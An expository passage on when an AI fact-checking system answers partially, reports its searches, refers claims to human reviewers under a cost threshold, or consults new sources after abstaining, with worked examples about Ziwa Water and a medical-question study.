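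A system can answer part of a question and decline the rest. Suppose a user asks when Ziwa Water was founded and how many people it employs. The founding date is 95% likely to be right because it comes from a company register, but the staff number is 50% likely to be right. If the two are independent, an answer that gives both has a 47.5% chance of being entirely right, so a system with a 75% threshold would decline the whole question. If it judges each part separately, it can give the date and abstain on the staff number. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, giving the date alone scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 on average.

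A partial answer can also be a narrower version of the claim. For the Myanmar earthquake, an assistant could give the latest official death toll with its date and add that the number may rise. Readers may remember the number and forget the date, so the assistant should put both in the same sentence.

A system that can't verify a claim should say what it searched. For example, it could say that a search of the county's website and two newspapers, in English and Swahili, found no mention of the firm's staff. This is more useful than "I couldn't verify this" because the user then knows where else to look, so the abstention hinders them less. In DeclineCraft, an assistant could have reported that wiki pages up to March 2025 list four kinds of horse armour, none of them copper. This is accurate and helps the player without denying that copper armour exists. The system should take the list of searches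 from its logs.

**Referring the question to a person.** Abstention can shift the burden to human reviewers, as Yang notes, so the cost of their time belongs in the calculation. Let *h* be the cost of a human check, including the delay, and suppose that the reviewer always gets the answer right. Referral then brings *b* − *h*, and the system should answer by itself only when

*p* > 1 − *h* / (*b* + *c*)

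With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, a check that costs 0.4 puts this threshold at 90%. The less a check costs, the more often the system should decline. If the check costs more than *a* + *b*, referral is worse than silence. In practice, reviewers receive the hardest claims and will sometimes be wrong. A newsroom that can check 50 claims a day is not helped by a system that sends it 500, unless the system puts the most harmful ones first.

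Ranjan and colleagues used "unknown" as a signal to consult another source. When GPT-5.5 gave that label to any option in a question, their system looked the option up in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, and then judged all the options again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

The lookups can't account for the whole gain. Only 64 of the options the model had first labelled "unknown" ended up right, which accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The rest came from options it had already judged. The published prompt for the second round includes an instruction to compare the options and a statement that exactly one is correct, information the model didn't have in the first round. A trial without the terminology brought almost no gain, but it covered only 100 questions.

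After an abstention, consulting a new source still makes more sense than searching the same documents again, which is what the DeclineCraft models did. For Ziwa Water, this would mean going from the web to the company register or the regulator. It also helped that every medical question had an answer. If some questions have no answer, a system that keeps looking until it finds one will eventually give an unsupported one, as in the Magma Cube example.

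For a breaking event, the system can rerun its search after a few hours. If the verdict changes, it should tell everyone who received the first reply, because few of them will ask again.

Waiting for a verdict is risky when people have to act. If someone posts that Ziwa Water has made 30 people ill, residents need to decide what to drink before anyone knows the cause. An assistant can tell them that the report is an hour old, that nobody has confirmed it, and which office is likely to investigate. Those who have another source of water can use it in the meantime without needing a verdict on the firm.

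Repeated searches may never find anything about a small firm that gets no press coverage. The system should stop after a set number of attempts, leave the claim unsettled, and record the date of the last search.
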